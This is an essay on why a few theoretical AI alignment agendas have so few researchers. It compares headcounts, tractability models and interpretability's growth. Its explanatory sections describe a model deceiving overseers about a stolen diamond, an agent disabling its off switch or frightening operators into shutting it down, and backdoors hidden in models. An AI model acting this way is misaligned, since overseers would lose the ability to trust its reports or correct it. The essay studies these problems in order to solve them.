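# Neglect and intractability as explanations for understaffed alignment agendas

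## The three agendas and how few people worked on them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field of technical work to keep future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. People in the field divide it into agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own goal, problems and method, usually with a few people or a single organisation behind them. Arb Research's yearly inventory, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists about seventy.

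Most alignment researchers study or adjust models that already exist. Researchers on a few agendas instead look for methods that would still work on a system more capable than the people checking it, and perhaps trying to mislead them. These agendas include eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments and formal corrigibility. Very few researchers have done theoretical work on these three for as long as anyone has counted them. One explanation is that capable people could have made progress but followed status, jobs and mentors elsewhere. The other is that the problems themselves kept people away, either because newcomers found no bounded problem to start on or because the problems were too hard for anybody.

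### What each agenda is after

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when humans cannot check. In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by working the locks and cameras, and the owners judge its performance from the video feed. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, so the feed looks normal. The system has modelled everything that happened in the room and in some sense represents that the diamond is gone. To get at this information, the owners train the system to answer questions, using cases where they already know the right answer. But it can score equally well on those cases by saying what it represents or by saying what a person watching the feed would believe. The two answers differ only when the person is fooled, and nobody can write correct training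 answers for cases that fool the people writing them. A solution to ELK would be a training method that reliably makes the system say what it represents. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded in 2021, posed the problem in this form.

ARC is also the main home of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate of a mathematical quantity. It falls short of proof, and anyone can revise it by pointing out structure it ignored. For example, a heuristic argument can estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by exactly two. A number near *n* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *n*. Treating the two members of a pair as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln *n*)² that both are prime, which adds up to roughly 6,250 pairs. But the two are not independent, since if *n* is odd then *n* + 2 is odd as well. Correcting for that, and for divisibility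 by 3, 5 and every larger prime, multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is within one per cent, although no step of the argument is a proof.

Researchers hope to reason about neural networks in the same way. A network is a very long formula whose fixed numbers are its weights, so how often it would do something catastrophic is a question about that formula. The usual way to answer is to sample, running the model on random inputs and counting the failures. If the bad behaviour occurs on one input in a billion, ten million runs have about a one per cent chance of showing it even once. An estimate worked out from the weights might still catch it. Arb Research describe the agenda's present target as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC's conjecture that this is possible with the same amount of compute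 is called the matching sampling principle. Besides estimating rare failures, the agenda is meant to detect when a model reaches a normal-looking output by an abnormal route. That would expose the photograph taped over the lens, which is how heuristic arguments connect to ELK.

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down. Researchers who study it formally look for a mathematical description of an agent's preferences from which this property follows. The usual test case is an off switch. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if its operators switch it off, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected score of 8 and disabling the switch gives it 10, so an agent that maximises its expected score disables the switch. If being switched off scores 12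 instead, the agent has a reason to press the switch itself or to frighten the operators into pressing it. If being switched off scores exactly 10, the agent is indifferent and has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to fit one to any machine it builds. The researchers want preferences with none of these faults.

Most people work on different methods. The largest group does what Arb call iterative alignment, adjusting a model by optimising its output. The familiar version is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model computes internally. Some researchers reverse-engineer the computation piece by piece, while others look for patterns of activity that go with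 a concept such as refusal or deception. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" that people can try to interpret.

The two groups also differ in how bad a case they are meant to handle. Arb Research list ELK, heuristic arguments and the theoretical part of corrigibility as aimed at the worst case, where AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive without practice. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) labels iterative alignment "optimistic-case".

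### The counts

Counts of researchers normally use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. Researchers can be counted by organisation or by agenda, but the two methods give results that are not very consistent.

A September 2025 tally lists 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 70 technical AI safety organisations, including 4 at ARC. No category in the tally is labelled corrigibility. The closest is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, which has 8 FTEs across three active groups. The interpretability groups have 122 FTEs, about 30 times as many as ARC.

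The total is a rough estimate. It includes 25 FTEs at groups that had closed or left technical research by 2024, and it counts Apart Research twice, once at 10 and once at 40. The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The compiler also gave each organisation a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, count as interpretability researchers. These flaws make little difference to the comparison. Even if Anthropic had no interpretability researchers, the remaining 82 would outnumber ARC by twenty to one.

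Counting by agenda is more relevant to the question. The figures below are estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs). The entries changed names and scope between the years, so each row pairs the closest matches.

| Line of work | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic arguments | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility | 1–10 | 1–10 in each of two entries |
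| Extracting latent knowledge | no entry of its own | 20–40 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 10–100 | 50–100 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | over 500 "in some sense" |

These figures are informed guesses. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, sorted them first with a language model and then by hand, and kept about 800. Then they asked ten friends to read the draft and fifty technical researchers to check the parts they knew. Some mistakes remained, and a reader from one company pointed out that its entry listed three real papers under invented titles. The same person can also appear under several entries, so adding up a column would count some people more than once. For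 example, John Wentworth and David Lorell appear under both corrigibility and natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts.

Most of the nine outputs that Arb lists in the row for latent knowledge are experiments on present-day models. Researchers train a model to keep a secret and try to extract it, or they fit a simple detector to a model's internal activity and test whether it can tell lies from truth. This work descends from ELK and shares its aim, but it does not try to solve the vault problem for a system that could fool every human check. In 2024 the reviewers gave that theoretical problem no entry of its own and cited it only as a cross-reference under other entries, such as ARC's heuristic arguments. ELK is therefore a mid-sized agenda of 20 to 40 people if one counts everyone trying to read what models believe, but if one counts only work on the theoretical problem,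 it has some part of the 1 to 10 people working on ARC's theory.

Corrigibility has a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of its two entries for 2025 covers formal models of how powerful agents behave and lists six people. The other covers a mix of work, including several cryptography papers on hiding backdoors in machine-learning models or removing them. The number of people who worked on formal corrigibility in the narrow sense of the off-switch problem is therefore probably smaller than the two ranges combined.

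For heuristic arguments, the list of names is more informative than the range. The 2024 edition lists six people, and the 2025 edition lists five of them. The sixth, Dávid Matolcsi, is now listed under critiques, for a post on the obstacles in ARC's agenda. Arb lists five outputs for heuristic arguments that year, compared with 44 for sparse autoencoders.

Estimates for 2023 add a little evidence about the trend. They put formal work on corrigibility at 3 people, ambitious interpretability at about 80 and iterative alignment at roughly 1,000, with no figure for ARC. The number of people working on sparse autoencoders clearly grew between 2024 and 2025. The estimates for the theoretical agendas did not change, but they are given as a range of 1 to 10, so a group could have grown from three people to nine without changing its estimate. The fall in iterative alignment from over 1,000 to over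 500 more likely reflects a different guess about who belongs in the category than people leaving the laboratories. Still, the theoretical agendas did not visibly keep pace with the whole field, which Arb Research estimated was growing by around 20 per cent a year.

### People the counts leave out

The tally by organisation most obviously undercounts academics. When it appeared, a reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that it measured the number of people employed at AI safety organisations, and the compiler agreed. Many academics do relevant work without using the label or belonging to such a group. The tally also undercounts independent researchers, since a list of organisations includes only the best known of them, and corrigibility in particular has relied on people working alone or in pairs.

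Unpublished work inside AI companies is harder to judge. Arb say their figures are off by an unknown factor because they see only public information. The tally by organisation lists 15 safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. These counts are consistent with more than 500 people working on iterative alignment only if most of the companies' training staff fall outside the definition.

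The Arb reviewers try to include early-stage work but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper on. This bias matters most for theory. Somebody who spent 2025 failing to find the right definition of a corrigible agent would barely show up in such a review, so the small agendas are probably somewhat larger than they look.

Uncounted researchers seem unlikely to close the gap. Heuristic arguments would need several dozen of them to match sparse autoencoders, and few outside contributions have surfaced. One is a 2025 paper by John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a conjecture from ARC's programme. The largest share of uncounted work is inside the companies, and presumably most of it is on methods that are already popular, since the companies' products depend on them. If so, a complete count would show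 a larger imbalance.

### "Almost nobody"

The number of people working on alignment also depends on what counts as alignment, which people argued about openly in June 2026. On June 12, *PSA* (Nguyen and peterbarnett, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett had just spoken to someone who assumed that a large share of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems well beyond human ability. They listed only ARC, "probably" a group called Sequent that had gone public the day before, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They wrote that most others in AI safety do less direct work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy, or building safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned.

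*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had already made this complaint in 2023, warning that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders supposed and that the research under way was "very much not on track". The 2026 post was milder. Its writers soon called their title unnecessarily provocative and changed it. The new title refers to people "directly" working on "superintelligent alignment". They also said they took no position on whether the situation was bad and that neither of them worked on alignment.

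The most substantial reply came from a commenter who considers ARC's work among the most promising there is but called the post a significant overstatement. The commenter estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising AI systems whose output is hard to judge, on how training generalises to new situations, on interpretability, and on provoking bad behaviour in order to study it. In the commenter's argument, whether this work counts depends on how superintelligence is reached. If developers first align systems slightly better than humans and then use those to help align the next ones, today's incremental methods are part of the solution. If such methods break down during a rapid rise in capability, only work built to hold at any level of capability counts, and the post's short list is about right. The commenter thought there was "a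 real chance" of a breakdown and was glad that some people were preparing for it.

Others in the discussion under *PSA* questioned which work should count. One asked why ARC's "ambitious, speculative version" of interpretability should count when work that builds on existing interpretability does not. Another questioned the inclusion of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, because the commenter thought it plainly would not hold at unlimited capability. The same commenter suggested a distinction that removes most of the disagreement, between techniques meant to work for AI of any capability and techniques meant to work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help with their successors. A handful of small groups work on the first kind, while a few hundred people, on a generous reading, work on the second.

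Several organisations, including CORAL, Geodesic Research and AE Studio, wrote in to say that they also worked on alignment. These three have about 20 people in total, according to the 2025 estimates. Nobody in the discussion claimed that the theoretical groups were large.

### Few people, or too few

An agenda is understaffed if an additional capable researcher would add more there than in the job they would otherwise take. Headcounts show only that an agenda is small, which is common in this field. Arb Research estimated that about fifteen other agendas had ten people or fewer, including the study of hidden messages in model output and a proposal for non-agentic "Scientist AI" backed by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in machine learning. It would be surprising if all of them were understaffed.

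Two agendas with five people each can call for opposite responses from a funder. In the first, the five might have a list of problems they have no time to attempt. In the second, they might have been stuck for two years on a single obstacle that also stops each new arrival. To tell the two cases apart, the funder has to know what a sixth person would work on.

Some people do make the stronger claim. The incoming head of ARC wrote in *Returning to ARC* that "the safety community is undervaluing this type of work", and gave this as one reason for turning down other options. The incoming head was well placed to judge the value of additional people, but was also about to recruit. The commenter who estimated a few hundred agreed on this point, and thought machine-learning researchers, policy makers and the effective altruism community were all "predictably underrating" foundational work.

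One participant in the same discussion took the opposite view, arguing that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see how it applied to AI built from large language models. The participant said that developers had reached human-level systems by trial and error, without any deep theory of intelligence, and that alignment would probably have to proceed the same way. If that is right, a handful of theorists may be enough. Someone pointed out in reply that ARC means to apply its methods directly to language models, and that many theorists had long expected such models to become very capable.

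These people agree about the headcount but disagree about what extra researchers could accomplish. On that question, the state of the problems matters more than anyone's general attitude to theory. ARC now reports that the matching sampling principle has given rise to "a host of concrete technical problems", so a researcher joining now would have a rather different job from one who joined before those problems existed.

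## What the competing explanations claim and predict

The fashion, entry-point and hardness explanations differ on what newcomers would have found before ARC's recent list of concrete problems existed.

### The premises

The fashion explanation holds that an agenda had problems newcomers could have solved, but that they went elsewhere because of status, jobs, funding or mentors. For this to be true, the problems must have been solvable with the mathematics and models available at the time, and enough capable people must have known the agenda well enough to consider it. It must also be true that more people would have joined if the agenda had matched others in pay, prestige and supervision. The part about rewards is the easiest to support, since job openings and salaries are often public. But interpretability could have had better jobs than ELK even if ELK had no problems that a newcomer could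 solve.

According to the entry-point explanation, an agenda was short of people because it offered newcomers no entry points. An entry point is a bounded problem that a newcomer can start on within weeks and whose solution experts would count as progress. The explanation assumes that most people need one, which seems right for anybody early in a career, because without one neither the newcomer nor the employer can tell after six months whether the work is going well. It also assumes that the agenda's existing researchers had few such problems to hand out. If both assumptions hold, people who were willing, paid and mentored would still have given up or never started. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the central problem can be solved.

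The hardness explanation is that even experts fail at the central problem, or that the problem is badly posed, meaning that nobody has said what would count as an answer. This explains understaffing only if newcomers have found out, either by trying the problem or by listening to people who had, because a hopeless problem that looks promising can attract many people.

Work on an agenda can be badly paid, have few entry points and also be very hard. A funder then needs to know which change would bring in people who produce results.

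### Starting and finishing

Squaring the circle was an easy problem to start on, although it turned out to be impossible. The task is to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. In the fifth century BC, Hippocrates of Chios managed the equivalent for certain crescents bounded by circular arcs, which looked like progress toward the circle. So many people went on to try that in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences refused to examine any more solutions. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the construction impossible by showing that π is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

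David Hilbert's decision problem was hard to start on but could be solved once it was stated precisely. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any statement of formal logic is valid. Logicians found procedures for some special classes of statements, but they could not prove that no general procedure existed because nobody had defined "mechanical procedure" precisely enough. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition and used it to prove that no general procedure exists. Turing was 23 and had learned of the problem from a lecture course the year before, so a funder in 1934 would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of progress that newcomers could contribute nothing.

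Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs, described this kind of reversal in a 1986 lecture on how to do important research. Scientists who could not solve a problem sometimes studied why not, and got an important result that way. Hamming also said that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack". He therefore did not consider time travel, teleportation or antigravity important problems, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

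In these terms, the fashion explanation requires that an attack existed and newcomers ignored it, while the hardness explanation requires that no attack existed. The entry-point explanation fits the intermediate case where a few insiders have an attack but cannot yet separate out parts of it for others to work on.

The test is less helpful for deciding what to fund, since somebody has to look for the attack first. Hamming thought that most great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they find a new idea relevant to one of them. If so, an agenda might have five people working on it and fifty more waiting for an opening, and a headcount would include only the five. Hamming also thought that the average scientist spends almost all their time on safe work they do not believe is important. That makes the fashion explanation more plausible in general,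 though it does not show that any particular agenda had an attack for people to ignore.

### What one more person is worth

The usual argument for moving people to small agendas relies on a formula from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 for choosing what to fund. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gave it a mathematical form. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers charity, multiplies three factors:

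- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose solving an entire problem is worth 1,000 units, so each percentage point is worth 10, and each 1 per cent increase in staff solves another 0.05 percentage points. Adding one person to a group of five increases staff by 20 per cent, which is worth 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 units. Adding one to a group of a hundred increases staff by 1 per cent, which is worth half a unit.

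This example assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of staff adds the same amount of value. If *R* people produce a value of *k* ln(*R*), where *k* is a constant that combines importance and tractability, one more person adds about *k*/*R*. An agenda of 5 therefore gains *k*/5 from the next person and an agenda of 100 gains *k*/100, which is 20 times less when *k* is equal. (The slope of the curve slightly overstates the gain from a whole extra person. The exact ratio is about 18.)

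Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gives a reason to expect this pattern. The reasoning applies to a field whose problems range in difficulty over several powers of ten, with about the same number at each level and no link between a problem's difficulty and the value of its solution. Solving all the ten-week problems takes ten times as much work as solving all the one-week problems, but the benefit is about the same. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore produces a similar amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next, and warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Both cautions apply to ELK and formal corrigibility, which are young and organised around a single central problem.

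Even if the formula holds, the twentyfold advantage can easily disappear. If *k* is 20 times smaller for the small agenda, the next person adds (*k*/20)/5, or *k*/100, the same as they would add to the large one. The advantage also disappears if both agendas have the same *k* but only 1 in 20 newcomers becomes productive on the small agenda, while every newcomer to the large one does. Smaller differences can also combine to eliminate it, such as a *k* four times smaller and only 1 in 5 newcomers becoming productive.

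Newcomers also take up veterans' time. If each one needs a tenth of a veteran's year, 20 newcomers use two of the group's five person-years. At a success rate of 1 in 20, the group gains one productive recruit, who must stay at least two years to make up for the time spent.

A twentyfold difference in *k*, enough to cancel the small agenda's advantage in the example, is well within the normal range. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) started with a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. For a problem ten times more tractable, one doubling is about enough to solve it. Kwa thought that most problems people seriously consider lie between these extremes, and used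 this to dispute casual claims that one cause is 100 times more tractable than another.

Kwa made exceptions for problems that may be impossible in theory and for problems with no plan of attack, and used Hamming's example of teleportation for both. One commenter connected this to AI risk, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment theory, reportedly saw no promising approach to the core problem.

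Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model helps separate the kinds of difficulty that could shrink tractability this much. It defines tractability as θ*p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the total effort so far, *y* is some larger total, and *p* is the chance that somebody finds a solution before the effort reaches *y*. The factor θ allows for the possibility that success is not yet plausible. Needing much more effort to reach a solution has little effect on tractability, because *y* enters only through the logarithm. If *p* stays the same and *y* rises from a hundred times the past effort to a million times, tractability falls only by a factor of three. A much larger fall requires a very small *p*, as with perpetual motion machines, or a very small θ, as with sending people to other stars.

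The hardness explanation mostly corresponds to a low *p*. The entry-point explanation is closer to a low θ, although θ describes the prospects of everyone working on the problem and entry points matter mainly to newcomers.

The model also divides by the total effort so far, whereas a headcount measures only present effort. Five people who have worked on an agenda for ten years have put in 50 person-years, while a hundred people who all arrived last year have put in 100. The small agenda's advantage is a factor of 2 by total effort instead of 20 by headcount, so an old agenda that has stayed small is less neglected than its headcount suggests.

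### Neglect as evidence of difficulty

The break-even calculation treats tractability as independent of headcount. A common objection is that a small headcount is a sign of low tractability. If all researchers were well informed and cared only about progress, they would keep moving to whichever agenda gained most from one more person, until one more person would add the same amount to every agenda that had any researchers. A newcomer could then not use headcount to choose among those agendas, and an empty agenda would probably be a bad choice.

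80,000 Hours accepts part of this, warning in its guide that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. It gives ageing as a doubtful case. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. A commenter on Kwa's post described a more practical obstacle. They had considered funding adaptation to extreme heat, but gave up after finding no organisation to give the money to.

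Proponents of the neglect explanation reply that researchers do not allocate themselves that well. 80,000 Hours argues that society's ways of doing good are "far from efficient", so neglect remains a good sign, all else being equal. Alignment researchers who choose an agenda are also choosing a salary, a supervisor and a publication record, none of which correlates closely with how much the work would help with a system that can deceive its overseers.

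The objection reduces the advantage more if tractable agendas rarely stay small. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agendas are tractable and the rest are hopeless, and that 30 per cent of the tractable ones and 90 per cent of the hopeless ones are small. A small agenda then has a 25 per cent chance of being tractable, against 87.5 per cent for a large one, and the twentyfold advantage shrinks to a little under six. With the other figures unchanged, the advantage would disappear only if about 4 per cent of tractable agendas were small. The objection is therefore a reason to discount small agendas, but it cancels their advantage only if researchers are rather efficient at finding and joining tractable ones.

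These calculations deserve little weight from anyone who can examine the problems directly. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that neglect is weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the problem. Past attempts are also more informative than a lack of attempts, so five capable people being stuck for years is stronger evidence against an agenda than a hundred people never having looked at it.

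### A newcomer's choice

Suppose a newcomer values each agenda at *pS* − *C*. In this model *p* is the newcomer's chance of getting a recognised result in the first couple of years, *S* is the social reward for it, such as a job or a reputation, and *C* is the cost of entry, such as months of unpaid study. A popular agenda with *p* = 0.6, *S* = 10 and *C* = 1 is worth 5. Another agenda might be worth only 2 for any of these reasons:

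- The reward is half as large (*S* = 5), as the fashion explanation would have it.
- Getting started costs four times as much (*C* = 4), as happens when newcomers must spend months looking for a problem.
- The chance of a result is half as large (*p* = 0.3) because the problem is hard.

The newcomer picks the popular agenda in every case, so anyone who sees only the headcount cannot tell which number kept the other agenda small.

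A rise in staff is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a funder doubles the reward on the hard agenda, its value rises to 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5, the same as the popular one, and newcomers arrive. But the problem is as hard as before, and only three in ten of them get a result. Growth after a funding increase therefore does not confirm that the agenda was understaffed because it was unfashionable. Testing that explanation requires looking at what the recruits produce.

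The chance of a result also differs from person to person. In the model in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), cautious laboratories have a dependable chance of success, while risky projects earn more credit when they succeed but their chance of success varies between laboratories. A theoretical agenda may be similar. Somebody who has spent five years on it might have a 50 per cent chance of a result, and a newcomer 5 per cent. Veterans would then have good reason to stay and newcomers to avoid it. A shortage of entry points would produce the same pattern.

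Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, add competition to the choice. In their model, the first scientist to solve a problem receives a reward *V* and the others receive nothing. Everyone who takes part pays a fixed entry cost *F* and gives up other work while the race lasts. Scientists differ in scientific capital, which covers ability, money, equipment and contacts. If *d* is the difficulty of the problem and *x* the opportunity cost, a participant can expect

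(*V* − *xd*) × (own share of the participants' total capital) − *F*.

Their example has *V* = 20, *d* = 5, *x* = 1 and *F* = 4, so a scientist expects 15 times their share, minus 4. Alice, a renowned scholar, has a capital of 10, Bob, in mid-career, has 5, and Carol, who is starting out, has 4. If only Alice and Bob take part, Alice can expect 6 and Bob 1. Carol would expect to lose about 0.8 by joining them, so she stays away. If nobody else worked on the problem, she could expect 11.

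Competition therefore makes an empty field attractive. In this model, a problem stays empty only if the reward is too small, the difficulty too great or the entry cost too high. These conditions correspond closely to the fashion, hardness and entry-point explanations. Carol's position shows that when a field is occupied, a fixed entry cost first keeps out people early in their careers. But Bergstrom and colleagues assume that everyone knows how important and how difficult the problem is. In alignment, people disagree about both, so some may stay away from a good agenda because they have misjudged it.

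*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) could put bounds on how often scientists' projects fail only by assuming that scientists choose their strategies purely to maximise citations. Under that assumption, if scientists are indifferent between two strategies and the papers from one earn twice as many citations on average, that strategy must succeed half as often. But if scientists also care about job security or enjoy a particular kind of work, the calculation no longer holds. Similarly, one can infer from a small headcount that an agenda is hard only by assuming that its rewards and barriers to entry were normal.

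### Changes that would separate the explanations

Changes in an agenda's circumstances are more informative, especially changes that affect only one of the three quantities. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Fashion | Entry points | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize contest on a bounded question | Good entries; people stay if jobs follow | Good entries, but few people find a next problem | Entries fail on objections the veterans already know |
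| New money alone | Staff and results both grow | Recruits drift to neighbouring topics | Staff may grow, but results do not |
| A restatement of the problem | Little change until the rewards improve | Newcomers arrive and get results at the old rewards | The same obstacle returns, or the original question turns out to have no answer |
| Outsiders who do not care about the field's status | They solve problems that others passed over | They cannot find where to begin | They begin, and get stuck where the veterans did |
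| Departure of veterans | They leave for better posts, with solvable problems still on their lists | Work stops, because only they knew what to try next | They leave because they no longer believe in the approach |

A prize contest offers newcomers money and recognition, but it also gives them a bounded question with a deadline and a judge. If ARC received good entries to a contest on ELK, for example, that would be evidence against hardness on that question, but it would not show whether newcomers had previously lacked a reward or a place to start. The entrants' experience over the following year is more informative. Fashion looks more likely if they want to continue but cannot find a paid position, while the agenda probably lacks entry points if they are offered one but cannot think what to work on.

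New money is a cleaner test only if nothing else changes with it. A large grant can also raise an agenda's status, or pay experienced researchers to write out problems that newcomers could work on. Some of the growth after such a grant would then come from easier ways to start.

Outsiders are the best test of the fashion explanation, because social reward has little influence on what they work on. A tenured mathematician who takes up corrigibility out of curiosity, for example, does not need a job at an AI company. If an outsider solved something, that would be good evidence that the agenda had problems within reach. But such people are rare, and a few failures would prove little. Even if each of ten outsiders had a one in ten chance of solving something, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of them did.

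A problem can lack entry points because it is badly posed, so restatements of it need careful interpretation. If newcomers start publishing on a new formulation, this supports the entry-point explanation if their results help with the original goal. If the results are only about the new formulation, the central problem may be as hard as before. Successful restatements also tend to come from people who have worked on the problem for years, in which case their earlier work was useful even though it produced no visible results.

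The reasons veterans give for leaving are also mixed evidence. Someone who moves to a better-paid job may sincerely come to think the old agenda was hopeless, and those who stay have a motive to think the opposite. A detailed account of where an approach failed is better evidence than either opinion because other people can check it.

### How popularity creates entry points

Fashion and a lack of entry points are related causes, because popular methods gain entry points as they spread. For example, a researcher publishes a result with its code, someone else turns the code into a tool that runs on an ordinary computer, and a student writes a tutorial. After a few dozen people have used the tool, mentors know which projects take three months, and reviewers know what a good result looks like. The next newcomer can start more easily and is more likely to get a result, so even someone who doesn't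 care about status will tend to choose the popular method.

A small agenda has more trouble getting this process started. Suppose a good tutorial takes 200 hours to write and saves each newcomer 50. It has to reach four newcomers to save as much time as it took to write, which might take a month on a popular agenda and four years on one that gets a single newcomer a year. The veterans on the small agenda can reasonably decide to spend the 200 hours on research instead, so newcomers still lack entry points. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase with effort at very small scales, and one reason they would is that a tutorial takes the same time to write however few people use it. In that case *k*/*R* is a poor estimate of the value of a sixth person. It may be too low for someone who writes the tutorial and too high for someone who needs it.

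Early differences in status can therefore leave an agenda without entry points years later, when status no longer matters much. Newcomers surveyed then would correctly report that they had nothing to start on, but their answers would not explain why. The explanation depends on whether the veterans could have produced starter problems given the time and money. Tutorials and tools can only pass on a method that somebody already has. If a funder pays veterans for six months to write a list of starter problems and they fail to produce one, more status would not have helped newcomers either.

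## Fashion, and the comparison with interpretability

By early 2023 interpretability had the status that the theoretical agendas lacked. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering branch, as "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". It credited Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, with useful earlier ideas such as ELK, but dismissed the newer work on heuristic arguments as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Apollo Research all had interpretability teams that year, while anyone who wanted a salary to work on heuristic arguments more or less had to get it from ARC.

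Newcomers chose areas that offered status and jobs. Charbel-Raphaël, who taught introductory courses in AI safety, gave figures on interpretability's popularity in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). At ARENA, a training course for technical AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons.

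The case for fashion is stronger because interpretability's ambitious goal was also very hard. The goal was a full account of how a model works, good enough to reveal a hidden intention to deceive. In 2023 researchers were far from it. One team tried to explain a single behaviour of a two-layer model, refined its hypothesis four times, and still accounted for only 86 per cent of the model's performance. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew up a scale of eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two would help against deception, and Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two.

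Interpretability has grown even though its final goal is very hard, so the difficulty of the goal cannot explain staffing by itself. Difficulty may still matter when the goal does not divide into parts. Somebody who works out how a model performs one small task has a result, even if nobody ever explains the rest of the model. But a method for ELK that works except when the system fools its overseers does not solve any of the problem, because ELK is only about that case.

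### What newcomers found in interpretability

At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a sequence of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda grouped the problems by type, such as studying very small language models, working out how a network performs a simple algorithm, or finding the parts of an ordinary model responsible for one behaviour. The sequence also included a guide to getting started. Nanda promoted the list to people outside the field in a talk called *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda polled the audience, found that many only "kind of" knew what the subject was, and told them the talk was "in part an ad" for the list.

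Newcomers also had shared software. TransformerLens is a library for inspecting and changing a language model's internal activity. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can type in a sentence and see which features of a sparse autoencoder respond to it. With these tools, a student could run an experiment on the first day and know by evening whether it had worked.

Much of the teaching took place at MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives examples of the tasks mentors set applicants. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. People could do this in a weekend, before anyone had hired or taught them. David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, asked applicants for their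 favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a question that only someone who already knew the mathematics could answer.

Nanda took 30 people into a month of online training that winter and kept 10 for the research phase. Prior experience was not essential. According to Nanda's 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, five of the eight scholars in a recent group had done very little interpretability before and were "doing fantastically" halfway through. Nanda had worked with about 60 scholars in total, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, roughly ten times the number of people the yearly reviews list under heuristic arguments. New problems also kept appearing, and in 2025 about 30 researchers from 18 organisations set out the next batch in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

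Figures from MATS show how quickly interpretability grew. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about a fifth of the 60 scholars' final projects were on mechanistic interpretability, and a third were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. The following winter, mechanistic interpretability featured in 37 per cent of the 63 scholars' talks, and interpretability of any kind in 52 per cent. The organisers thought this was too much and planned to move places to evaluations, control (safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned) and methods for supervising AI, but did not mention moving any to theory.

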